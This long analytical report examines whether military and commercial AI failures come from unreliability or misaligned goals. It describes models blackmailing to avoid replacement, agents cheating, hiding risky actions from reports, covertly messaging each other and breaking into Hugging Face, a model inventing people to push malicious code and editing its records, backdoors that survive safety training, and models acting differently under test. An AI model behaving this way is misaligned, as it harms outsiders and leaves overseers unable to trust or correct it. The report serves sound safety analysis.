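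More capability can also make an ordinary accident worse. Hawley argues that as Patriot became more automated and more lethal, its crews came to supervise it rather than operate it, but the Army did not change their training. The more capable weapon was therefore more dangerous in their hands, although nothing was wrong with its goal.

Ordinary faults can escape testing too. Patriot's clock error was tiny in the first hour, and the Tornado's identification equipment passed its check on the ground. A test can also expose a wrong goal if it includes the right situation, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The more important difference is what engineers can do after a test misses a problem. GAO's investigators confirmed the cause of the Dhahran failure by examining the programs and individual machine instructions, but engineers cannot yet confirm the cause of a large network's failure by examining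 its weights.

Retraining may not remove the problem either. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they encountered a trigger, and then to do something harmful. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior persisted through further safety training. The researchers planted the behavior on purpose, so the experiment shows that tests can miss it, but doesn't show that it is likely to arise by itself.

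An error can compound without a wrong goal, as the Patriot's did at Dhahran when it grew almost a hundredfold in 100 hours. A wrong goal also need not cause errors to compound. When language models learned to choose option A, one wrong answer did not lead to a worse one. But a wrong goal can lead a system to interfere with repairs. Restarting a Patriot cleared the error, and the machine did not try to bring it back. An agent that plans ahead might look for a way around a correction, though only under the conditions that would also lead it to resist being switched off. This difference is serious, but it applies to far fewer systems than the word "misalignment" does.

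### What a clean test record proves

If a system has a probability *p* of failing each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, this is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. For other numbers of trials, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

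The result holds only for conditions like those in the test and if the trials are independent. If the testers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the system responded the same way each time to a given scenario, they would have only 30 independent results. The limit would be about 9.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

Suppose the system has a wrong goal that changes its behavior only in one rare situation, such as a particular arrangement of decoys, which comes up on average once in 10,000 trials. The chance that 3,000 trials include it at least once is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Testers would need about 30,000 trials to raise that chance to 95 percent.

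Their claim would still be correct, since a failure rate of one in 10,000 is below one in 1,000. It would become false if an enemy discovered which arrangement of decoys to use. An enemy who set up that arrangement in half of all engagements would raise the failure rate to 50 percent, 5,000 times the rate in testing.

Tests can also miss ordinary faults that are rare. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in 2003 while about 60 Patriot units were in the field, which allows for as many as 2.46 million encounters. If each encounter had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a mistaken launch, that many encounters would produce two or three mistaken launches on average. A test of 3,000 encounters would have had only a 0.3 percent chance of producing even one.

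An enemy can also exploit an ordinary fault, for instance by painting a vehicle so that a classifier misses it. Testers therefore can't use reliability statistics to distinguish a wrong goal from any other rare problem. Unlike an ordinary fault, however, a wrong goal may lead to behavior that looks competent to operators when the rare situation arises.

### Looking for worst cases and right reasons

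The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) goes beyond counting failures and tells testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Testers traditionally try a planned set of conditions and estimate what would happen in between. This works for an aircraft, whose performance usually changes smoothly, but a trained network can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. The method therefore tends to make such a network look more predictable than it is.

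The guidebook suggests adversarial searches, which use the result of each test to help choose the next. These can greatly improve the odds. If a search raised the chance of producing the rare arrangement of decoys from one in 10,000 to one in 100 per trial, 300 trials would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. But the search tools need an approved simulator and can find only situations that the simulator can produce. Testers also need a way to recognize bad behavior, which is difficult if the agent is good at making its score look right.

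The guidebook also calls for evidence that a model makes its decisions for the right reasons and didn't just get lucky in a few tests. Metamorphic testing, one of the methods it describes, could help detect goal misgeneralization. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. In CoinRun, moving the coin should change the agent's route. An agent that kept heading right would fail this check, even if the tester didn't know the best route. But the tester has to think of moving the coin, not just changing the background color.

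The guidebook has a short section on reward hacking, which it compares to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work in return. It advises developers to align the reward with mission success and to test early for loopholes. This is good advice for fixing a badly designed reward, but it does not help with goal misgeneralization.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes five criteria for deciding whether a military AI system is ready to field. One is "justified confidence", which rests on tested performance. Alignment is a separate requirement, defined as how well the system's objectives and behavior match the goals and limits that commanders set. For example, a loitering munition should respect a cease-fire and not look for targets outside its authorization.

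A separate criterion would at least make somebody responsible for asking about the system's objective. But Browne and Bailey admit that alignment is hard to measure, and suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. Such a result would have the same statistical limits as any other clean test record.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in the field. That is true of a fuse, but a language model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behavior. According to CNAS, in some misalignment evaluations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

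A model's ability to recognize tests matters if it changes how the model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing tests, the model became more likely to misbehave. This suggests that some of its good behavior depended on suspecting a test, but it is not conclusive, because the suppression could have disturbed other things in the network too.

If a model can recognise tests, their results can understate how often it will misbehave. Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 1 percent of missions but never does so when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and never mistakes a real mission for one, testers will observe the action in only 0.2 percent of trials. The chance of seeing no violations in 300 trials is about 55 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the model never suspected a test. Running many more trials would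 only give testers a more precise estimate of a rate that is five times too low.

The models that Anthropic released in 2026 still showed evaluation awareness. The system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic describes the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as significant and adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words. *Section 4a*, an online digest of the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of behavioral audit transcripts.

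The 29 percent figure comes from inspecting the model's internal activity as well as its words, and the tests were different, so it does not show that awareness has fallen since Sonnet 4.5. It suggests that testers who only read what a model writes will miss some cases. CNAS recommends building test environments that closely imitate real national security systems, much as cyber ranges imitate real networks. That should help with language models, although a more capable model may also be better at spotting the remaining differences. This problem does not arise with a small vision classifier, which has no concept of a test.

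### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A safety engineer could fairly object that the contrast between reliability and alignment leaves out an established field. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe, because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), treats safety as a problem of controlling how the parts interact. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, uses STAMP to analyse the loss of the Tornado.

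In STAMP, anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal (the safety constraints it must enforce), a way to act, feedback, and a model of the process. Accidents most often happen when that model doesn't match reality. The Patriot crew had to avoid launching at friendly aircraft, and could fire or hold fire. Their feedback was a missile symbol on a screen and the absence of an identification signal, so they believed a missile was coming towards them. McCarthy notes that the battery depended on a single source of identification, and that source failed. The Tornado's equipment probably broke, so this is not a pure example of an accident in which every part worked. But the broad missile criteria and the crew's training would have been dangerous even with more reliable equipment.

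This approach does much more than count failures, and some of it works without any knowledge of a system's learned objective. The hypothetical base-defence agent, for example, moves its sensor to make hostile tracks disappear from the display. A STAMP analyst would ask which of the agent's actions could endanger the base, and would probably identify turning the sensor away during an attack. The designers could then remove that danger, whatever the agent was trying to achieve, by forbidding the action or adding a second sensor that the agent cannot move.

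STAMP is less helpful in explaining why the agent moved the sensor. In a STAMP analysis, the goal is a duty that people assign to the controller, and the analyst looks for reasons the controller did not fulfil it, such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the situation. The base-defence agent has plenty of feedback and an accurate picture of how its display works. An analyst who assumed it was trying to stop attackers might give it better data, which could help it hide its misses. Forbidding the agent to move the sensor would leave its other loopholes open.

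An analyst needs evidence about the agent's learned objective to predict which loophole it will use next. When that evidence is missing, it is safer to assume that the objective may be wrong and check whether the controls would still hold. CNAS recommends exercises that do this. Human testers receive the access that a misaligned model would have, such as the ability to send emails or open code repositories, and look for ways to cause harm that the safeguards would not stop.

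## What have AI agents done when given long, hard tasks?

Most of the evidence comes from commercial language models, because civilian developers publish far more about their agents' misbehavior than armed forces do. Some of it comes from highly artificial experiments, such as one in which researchers invented a company and wrote its emails to see whether a model would resort to blackmail. The evidence also includes real incidents. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated test broke into a company's computers.

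### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests of 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

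Critics reasonably called the scenario unrealistic. The researchers had put the secret next to the threat and left the model few ordinary ways to object, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction might have just continued the story. Anthropic conceded much of this and said it knew of no such behavior in real use. Nobody can use these rates to estimate how often a deployed assistant would blackmail anyone.

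One result counts against the idea that the models were only acting. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was in a test. If the model had only been acting, its blackmail rate would probably not have differed in this way. But these conclusions are the model's own statements, and they may not reflect what produced the behavior.

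In this case, the researchers gave the models their goal. The models gave too little weight to limits that any employer would insist on if asked, and those limits are part of the intended objective. Much of the later evidence follows the same pattern.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a language model to simulate a cybersecurity test so that the agent's actions could not affect anyone. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside the test more often than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. For example, it used invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

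### How often agents cheat at ordinary work

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, tests agents on jobs that are more ordinary. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

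The best and worst models differ by a factor of almost 80. A buyer who thinks of models as tools that differ mainly in price and skill would have no reason to look for this gap.

The low figures deserve some caution. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could, at 95 percent confidence, cheat in up to about 11 percent of similar ones. Faisal notes that the confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5) and that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. A good score on ordinary work may also be a poor guide to behavior on harder or more dangerous work. GPT-6 Astra, which did badly in AISI's simulations, is closely related to the model that came top in Gray Swan's test, though the two are different releases.

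AISI has also looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters called a flag while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded from this that training methods matter a great deal, which fits Gray Swan's results.

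AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Some may have honestly misread the rules. Either way, a supervisor who relies on an agent's own account will miss some cheating.

### Improvising around everyday errors

AI agents can exceed their authority even when nobody attacks them or asks for anything harmful. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or fetching data from a website, and simulated common network faults: a missing file, a dead link, a refused permission, a site that rejects too many requests. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or about 65 percent, the agent had what the researchers call an "accidental meltdown", meaning it did at least one thing they rated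 a medium or high risk.

In one run, a website kept blocking an agent's requests for a data file. The agent tried archives and third-party services, then came across the site owner's résumé and sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the data. It then searched the owner's public code for the file until time ran out. In a trial run, an agent hit a dead link and collected text files from a researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of safety-test questions, including requests for help with a bioweapon. Reading it got the team's OpenAI account blocked, and university administrators and campus security eventually got involved.

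The agents left about half of their risky behaviors out of their final reports to the user. They left out 41 percent of the risky actions that succeeded, so the omissions were not just failed attempts.

This could be unreliability or goal divergence, and there is evidence for each. Some meltdowns were plain incompetence. One agent downloaded a web page, mistook it for the dataset it wanted, and reported meaningless findings with confidence. The results also depended heavily on the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. Jha and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, in four harnesses and sent it to a dead link 120 times in each. They counted these medium- and high-risk behaviors:

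| Behavior after a dead link | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching widely for related sites and files | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Contacting outsiders, or planning to | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Making false or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakening the security of a connection | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

The weights were the same in every column, so a goal stored in the model can't explain the differences by itself. An engineer could reasonably read the table as comparing four products with different failure rates, and choose the one whose failures do the least harm.

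Yet many of the agents stayed competent throughout. When one approach failed, they found another, as a system pursuing a goal would. Runs with meltdowns were longer than other runs in which agents encountered errors, and giving GPT-5 more time to think did not reduce the rate of meltdowns. Across OpenAI's models, five of the 13 kinds of risky behavior became more common with each increase in capability, though the smaller samples for models other than GPT-5 make that trend uncertain.

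Jha and colleagues also checked 406 successful, error-free runs and found one medium-risk behavior and no high-risk ones. This pattern has the same structure as the CoinRun experiment, because the goals "get the file" and "get the file without overstepping" lead to the same actions until the link breaks. Nobody has traced these habits to particular rewards, so the comparison is a hypothesis about their origin. But it explains the successful workarounds better than unreliability does, though the misread web page is an ordinary mistake.

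The choice between the two descriptions affects what a tester records. If the requirement is that the agent retrieves the file, an agent that gets around a restriction to do so has passed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began with a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and has to build a working attack on it, then prove that the attack worked by retrieving a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it turned off the safeguards it uses with customers and let some agents work for much longer than its products allow. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

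OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit the weakness so that it could measure their skill, but the specified objective was a flag that an automated scorer would accept. Many agents tried to get a flag accepted by other means. They found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Faisal. They also reached the internet and used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later.

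There had been warnings before the agents' traffic brought the shared service down on 4 July. In May, during training, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note for any other agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' network activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage, OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had a new way to leave messages and were back on the internet.

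This sequence of events is probably the clearest example so far of what treating AI as a tool can hide. Staff repaired the server competently, as they would any compromised server, but the repair did nothing about what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages.

#### Why it happened

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. In the company's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed with one another. Some of them may only be very difficult, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them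 reason for longer.

The agents cheated when tasks were hard, but their readiness to cheat seems to have come partly from training. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that produced these models. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but was not supposed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behavior. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, and training reinforced that behavior too.

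These are cases of reward hacking. The message board may have a different origin. OpenAI trains models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings where they had neither the tool nor permission to cooperate. That looks more like goal misgeneralization, because the models kept doing what had been right in training in settings where it was wrong. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

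*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests how a few cheats could become hundreds. Vaid ran 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, in preregistered experiments. Among agents that knew passing the visible tests was enough and had no colleagues' work to look at, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen a colleague's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with no record to copy from, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. A commander who supervises many agents therefore can't treat their errors as independent, and catching one cheat may not stop other agents from learning it.

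After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI also found that, in each run it checked, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

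A hundredfold reduction is large, and it is evidence against the idea that these models are determined to break out. But the number of attacks that remain depends on the starting rate. If an agent attacked outside systems in 5 percent of very hard tasks, a hundredfold drop would still leave attacks in 5 of every 10,000 tasks. The experiments also changed the harness and the instructions together, so they do not show which one caused the reduction. An army could not simply copy this setup for an offensive cyber agent, because some safeguards that restrain a customer's agent would also stop an offensive agent from doing its job.

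#### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a different view in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In METR's view, the agents appear to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already knew how to produce a correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it or alter the record. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built such a check, and a flag obtained by plain cheating would have passed.

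Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some also ran experiments that put their own task at risk so that others could learn from the result. A number of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances, which in some cases may explain this behaviour more simply than loyalty to the group.

The evidence about motives has weaknesses. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they worked from all came from agents that had used the message board, so the transcripts can't show how the many other agents in the test reacted to impossible tasks. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read them. METR also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated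 contained small passages that the agents being tested had falsified. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no tampering it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Neither account explains the discrepancy, which matters because an investigation of an agent's motives depends on those records.

### Other agents that went beyond their tasks

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation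 incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

These cases fit the tool framing better than the Hugging Face attack does. People gave the models a false picture of their surroundings, and the models attacked what they had reason to think were practice targets, much as the Patriot crew fired at what its screen showed as a missile. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both its security arrangements and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

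False information is a weaker excuse in the incident AISI discovered on 28 July, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

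AISI found that mistakes in some of the prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI also had not told the agent not to deceive outsiders, because it assumed a model with alignment training would not need that instruction. Neither fully explains the behavior, since in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

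Newer models did better when Anthropic and AISI tested them for similar behavior, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested.

All of these incidents took place during hacking tests, but a milder version of the problem also exists outside them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal and that the behavior was much less serious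 than the break-ins.

Evidence from outside the laboratories is plentiful but poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users of AI agents, which nobody has verified. A language model labelled 43 percent of them as overeagerness, 17 percent as destructive actions and 7 percent as unauthorised access, with some complaints in more than one group. It rated 3.4 percent as severe. People who had no trouble with their agents had little reason to write in, so these figures don't show how common such behaviour is. Still, the complaints make it hard to argue that agents overstep only when asked to hack.

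### Did the agents follow their score or a different goal?

*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) quotes two experts who interpret the 2026 incidents differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave more weight to how agents from several developers kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised. The developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this but have not managed to.

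Mitchell's view explains much of what happened. The agents in the worst incidents were working on hacking tasks with their safeguards switched off, and their instructions were often defective. They mostly worked towards the result that would count as success, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers in addition to automated graders. These incidents can all be explained without assuming that an agent had a lasting plan of its own.

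According to METR, the agents at OpenAI could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out, but they attacked another company instead because they were mistaken about how the scorer worked. The actual scoring rule would therefore have been a poor guide to their behavior. A better guide would have been something like "make the work look acceptable to whoever checks it", which is a learned objective by the definition used here. Nobody had assigned the agents that objective. OpenAI had asked for working attacks on particular programs, and the agents knew they were doing something else.

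So the two interpretations overlap more than one would expect from the debate between them. An agent that learned in training to value a passing score will look obedient except where the score differs from what people want, and there it will seem to have its own agenda. The evidence supports this limited kind of divergent goal much more than it supports the idea that the agents wanted power or survival for its own sake.

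If the agents were only pursuing a high score, the tool framing needs just a small change. Analysts would add bad specification to malfunction and misuse as a source of risk, and would check the score, the instructions and whether the task is possible. The hundredfold drop under OpenAI's normal set-up suggests that these checks are worth making. But a military customer could make them only in part. It writes the prompt, while the model learned to value passing from rewards in the supplier's training runs, which the customer may never see.

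If the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, the tool framing is wrong about who sets the objective, and correcting one instruction or closing one gap may only change how they pursue that goal. This happened at OpenAI between 4 and 8 July. Before restarting the test, an analyst who took the possibility of an unassigned goal seriously would have wanted to know why the agents had been leaving each other messages.

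## What does the evidence from military settings show?

There is much less evidence of goal divergence from military settings than from laboratories. The best-known story of a military AI turning on its operator describes something that never happened. Most of the experiments are games. The wartime failure most widely blamed on AI, a missile strike on an Iranian school, seems to have started with an out-of-date database entry.

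### Fielded systems

CNAS argues that misalignment is a distinct danger for national security, but its examples all come from experiments and commercial models. It would probably have cited a case from a fielded military system if it had one. CNAS also observed in March 2026 that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use, but that was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

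In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list 26 military systems that use AI, 14 of them already deployed. The dangers they describe are mostly errors of perception. For example, a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert, or a border patrol system might mistake warning shots for an attack. They do not describe a fielded system that understood its situation and competently pursued the wrong goal. But neither they nor CNAS set out to collect incidents, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that no such failure has occurred.

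There may also be few fielded systems in which it could occur. Many of the 26 recognise targets or steer a vehicle and do little planning. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines agents built on language models that would combine battlefield data for commanders, and says it is unclear how much progress armed forces have made with them. Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the defence company Anduril, is a likely place to use such an agent, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it has one at its core.

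If a deployed agent had a wrong goal, investigators might not recognise it. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks an agent to find out which of several trucks a hostage may be in. The agent decides which sensors to use, how much weight to give a glimpse of blue clothing, and when it has enough evidence to answer. Suppose training had rewarded fast answers, and the agent had learned to stop looking sooner than the commander would want. If it picked the wrong truck, the mistake would look like any other intelligence error. Investigators would have to compare many of its searches to see that it habitually stopped too soon.

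### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the strike killed more than 120 children. Other counts are higher. KEYT cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died.

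People had good reason to ask about AI's role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

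The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base and gained public entrances and a sports field, according to Just Security. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used those data to create the strike coordinates, according to the military's preliminary findings as reported by The New York Times (2026).

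Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. In March, officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises that report, but the title, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause.

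It is also unclear what people relied on the software to do. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Yet The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a different part of the targeting process from the one where staff relied on Maven.

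Ordinary error explains what is publicly known. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. If it did, it recommended a building that the database listed as military, and a system with exactly the same aims as its commander could have made the same recommendation from that data. Evidence of goal divergence would be, for example, that Maven had the newer images but passed over them because its training rewarded it for producing more targets. None of these accounts describes anything like that. The closest thing to a proxy goal was the officials' wish to save time, if they did skip the checks for that reason.

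According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had hit the school by accident. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding that US forces aimed at the building is consistent with the database error, because they could have believed the school was a naval facility.

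Military AI can cause harm even without pursuing a wrong goal. Lawfare argues that AI magnifies old sources of error by letting forces engage more targets faster. If one in every 1,000 target entries wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a list of 50 targets has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one such building, and a list of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. Better data and slower checks would reduce that risk whatever goal the software had learned.

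#### How much secrecy hides

KEYT reported that the investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. The government had still not formally released them in early July, more than 120 days after the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished on 23 October and AI's role as unresolved.

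This strike killed well over 100 people and prompted a UN inquiry and questions from two groups of lawmakers. A software agent that quietly collected passwords on a classified network would attract far less attention. If the public learned enough to diagnose only one such incident in ten, and five had occurred, there would be a 59 percent chance that the public had heard about none of them. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but any low figure would support the same point. A handful of cases could therefore exist without any being public, though the lack of public cases is no reason to assume that they do.

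### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about an AI-enabled drone. Its mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final permission to strike. The society's original summary of the talk, preserved in Willison (2023), presented the story as a simulated test. In the story, training had reinforced the drone for destroying missile sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. After further training taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using, according to PolitiFact.

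The story spread widely online. On 2 June, the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* also quotes Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of what a real drone has done or would do.

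It is still a useful illustration of reward hacking because readers can check what would have to be true for it to happen. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, earns one point for each site it destroys, and has an operator who forbids four of the strikes. Obeying earns six points, while silencing the operator and destroying every site earns ten. A penalty of more than four points for killing the operator makes obeying score higher than killing, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and still leads to ten points. The penalty discourages one way of silencing the operator without removing the incentive to do so, much as OpenAI's repairs in July 2026 changed an action without removing the reason for it.

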